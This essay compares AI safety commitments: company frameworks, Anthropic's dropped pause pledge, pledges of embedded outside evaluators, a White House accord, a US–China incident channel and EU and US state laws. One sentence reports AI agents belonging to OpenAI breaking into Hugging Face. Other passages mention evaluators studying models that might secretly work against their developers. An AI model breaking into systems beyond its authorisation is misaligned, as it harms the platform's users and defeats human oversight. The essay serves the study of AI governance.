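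In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) judged the twelve published frameworks on 65 criteria. The median score was about 18%, and a company that adopted every competitor's best practices would have scored 54%. Many commitments were too vague for readers to tell whether a company had kept them. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) also reports that it is often unclear whether companies follow their own frameworks. Anthropic and G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, had promised to commission outside reviews of their compliance.

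### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic published its own framework in September 2023, before the Seoul summit. In it, the company promised to pause training if its safeguards fell behind what its models could do, which would have cost it more than almost any other voluntary AI commitment.

Anthropic's pledge to pause did not clearly define when a pause would be required, because the company itself would judge both how dangerous its models were and whether its safeguards were adequate. In February 2026 it replaced the policy and dropped the pledge. Under the new version, it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

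This is hard to call a breach, because Anthropic had not announced that its safeguards had fallen behind and could amend its own policy at any time. A more exact trigger would have made the retreat more obvious, but Anthropic would still not have needed anyone's permission. By contrast, the United States could not change its plutonium disposal method without Russia's consent.

There is a reasonable case for dropping the pledge, since a company that pauses alone may let a less careful competitor take the lead. Armed groups refuse to disarm first for much the same reason, and negotiators usually respond by making each side's step depend on the other's. Anthropic, by contrast, had promised to act whatever its competitors did.

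### Two pledges of "employee-level" access

In July 2026 AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive called for slower progress across the industry. He proposed three steps but committed Anthropic to only one, which was to give outside evaluators "permanent, employee-level access" so that they could check whether the company followed its safety measures, report on incidents and assess models during training.

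Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, replied the same day that independent evaluators with "employee-like access" were a great idea and that "we will do the same", according to *Sam Altman, Elon Musk support Anthropic CEO's call to pace AI development* (2026). Neither man gave a date or named an evaluator.

Anthropic then granted employee-level access to METR, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour (CNA, *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*), while OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other groups, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. A critical blogger quotes the agreements at length (thezvi, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*).

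| | Anthropic with METR | OpenAI with four groups |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 15 October, 33 days after the pledge | 16 November, 65 days after the pledge |
| Access | Company hardware, offices and systems, roughly as for Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, records and staff, agreed for each project |
| Duration | Pledged as permanent | Four months for Apollo, six weeks for Transluce's first project |
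| Limits | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | No access to Slack, the internal chat system, and limits on whom evaluators may talk to |
| Publication | No veto over findings, but Anthropic can require narrow redactions | Varies: Transluce cannot publish results on internal-only models |

Anthropic has nearly kept its promise in the case of METR, which has six people inside the company. Its other evaluators have less access. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's latest risk report, needs approval before it can publish.

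Anthropic's first named evaluator was the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays Accenture directly and that the two already ran a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. The monitors in Aceh were not business partners of either GAM or the Indonesian government.

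OpenAI's agreements look more like separate research projects. METR had proposed a broader survey, but it will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful actions. Apollo will assess whether models could secretly work against their developers. None of the four groups will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, which thezvi considers the main job of an embedded evaluator.

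Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed also called the agreements a retreat from Altman's pledge. They may have a grievance. OpenAI accused them of mishandling sensitive information, while two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). But the companies and evaluators themselves published the agreements' short durations and narrow scopes, so those facts do not depend on the researchers' word. OpenAI describes the agreements as a first phase and has discussed broader work with METR and Transluce.

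"Employee-level access" is imprecise, because a receptionist and a senior engineer at the same company can open very different files. Anthropic made the phrase more specific by comparing METR's access with that of its risk assessors. OpenAI never adopted a similar comparison. Critics could still measure the agreements against the phrase, because ordinary employees can use Slack and usually stay longer than six weeks.

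Anthropic's pledge was the more detailed of the two, since it listed what the evaluators would do, and so far Anthropic has carried it out more fully. Anthropic also came up with the idea, while Altman was responding to a competitor within hours. Anthropic may have been more willing from the start, which would explain both the extra detail and the better result.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page with four promises. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes much of it. Each company would:

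- run "robust internal controls" on its models, covering risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons
- have an internal team make sure the controls work
- work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator"
- designate an independent committee of its board to oversee all this.

The last promise is the easiest to check, since a company either has such a committee or does not. "Robust" could mean almost anything. Kumari, in *US AI accord*, points out that the companies did not agree on a common auditor or a single way of testing. They said instead that they would meet regularly to set standards. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors, though Desai's own firm sells such assessments.

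The Accord also sets no dates, so a company that had not hired an auditor by December was not late, and would not have been late a year later.

OpenAI presented its November agreements as meeting the Accord. Even thezvi finds that plausible, but argues that the agreements fall short of Altman's pledge. OpenAI would therefore get a higher compliance score on the Accord, which is vaguer, than on Altman's more demanding pledge, based on the same agreements.

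Defenders of the Accord could reply that it got six competitors to accept outside checks in principle, including some that had made no pledge earlier that month. The signatories also agreed that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Amodei has since proposed principles for such laws in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

### The US–China dialogue

Trump and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, agreed in late September 2026 to hold talks on AI and set up a channel for warning each other about incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House as saying the next exchange would occur "by November 2026" and China's State Council as saying it would occur "in November 2026". Read strictly, the American wording could mean before November began.

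The American statement also covers "super intelligence", while the Chinese one covers AI. The difference is probably only in vocabulary, because Trump had already complained on social media about the word AI and coined the new term himself. But officials running the channel will need one definition of an incident.

The United States and China still need to decide when to use their AI incident channel. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) reports that the White House did not say when the channel would start, which incidents would count or what information each side would share. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents. He says they would then need a common threshold for notifying each other,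 and probably technical staff to do it.

*US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), published on 11 November by the Russian state news agency Sputnik, reported that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the dialogue as established but said the two countries were still setting up the channel. It is unclear whether the exchange due in November took place.

The two governments may not have been able to agree on exact terms. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, suggested that the summit's limited results might already be close to the most they could manage. Signing requires little of either side, and even a vague channel might help in a crisis if someone answers. But such a channel can't show whether either government would accept inspectors or a limit on training, since neither has promised anything of the kind.

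### What binding laws specify

The European Union's AI Act is far more specific, and companies must obey it. Since 2 August 2025, developers of new general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, have had to keep technical documentation and publish a summary of their training data.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, though increasingly capable models will fall below that figure as training becomes more efficient. Its developer has two weeks to notify the European Commission that the model meets the threshold. The developer must also test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Commission can fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

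Some terms are still open to interpretation, such as the requirement that developers report serious incidents "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice adds detail, but companies can refuse to sign it, as Meta did in 2025.

Legislators also moved some of the dates in July 2026:

| Duty | Original date | Date now |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for new general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
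| Commission can fine their developers | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Rules for general-purpose models released before August 2025 | 2 August 2027 | Unchanged |
| Rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

A date set in law can therefore be delayed, as El Salvador's timetable was. But the Parliament and the member governments had to agree on the change in public, whereas Anthropic dropped its pledge by rewriting its own policy.

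American states have passed narrower laws. Since January 2026, California has required developers that train models with more than 10^26 FLOP to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Illinois will require audits from 2028.

California law also requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, both of which were previously voluntary. This requirement does not make the frameworks clearer. If a company's framework is as vague as those Stelling and colleagues examined, a prosecutor may struggle to prove that the company broke it.

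### Were the specific commitments kept more often?

Companies have not clearly kept specific voluntary promises better than vague ones. At Seoul, companies promised to publish a framework by a fixed date, an act that is easy to recognize, and 60% did so. The White House commitments, which had mostly open terms and no date beyond "immediately", scored 53% on average. The two figures are hardly comparable, because the Seoul figure counts published documents, while the White House figure depends on how generously researchers treated vague wording. Publishing a framework also takes less work than securing model weights, which was one of the White House commitments.

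Outsiders could check specific commitments more easily than vague ones. They can list the eight companies that published no framework, but they cannot say with confidence which companies would have stopped a dangerous model, or whether Meta does enough to protect children.

The effect of legal force is harder to isolate. Only the EU's duties for general-purpose models rate as fixed, or mostly fixed, on all three points, and they are also backed by fines. If companies obey these duties more fully than they kept their voluntary promises, the reason may be the fines rather than the exact terms. A fair test would need a voluntary commitment with equally exact terms, or a binding one as vague as the Accord. California's duty to follow a framework comes close to a vague binding commitment, because companies' frameworks can vary widely in detail. Researchers could compare how companies with precise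 and vague frameworks behave under the same law.

The commitments also differ in age, which affects how well they appear to have been kept. Companies had more than a year to act on the White House commitments before Wang and colleagues scored them, but time also lets a company change its mind. Anthropic's pledge to pause lasted almost two and a half years. By December 2026 the evaluator pledges and the Accord were less than three months old, and the Commission had been able to fine developers of general-purpose models for only four months. Early results, good or bad, are weak evidence about whether anyone will keep a promise that requires sacrifice.

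The evaluator pledges face an early test in 2027. Apollo's four months at OpenAI should end around March if they began when the agreement was signed, and Transluce hopes to start a longer project early in the year. Altman set no deadline for his pledge, but OpenAI will have abandoned it if these pilots end and the company arranges nothing broader.
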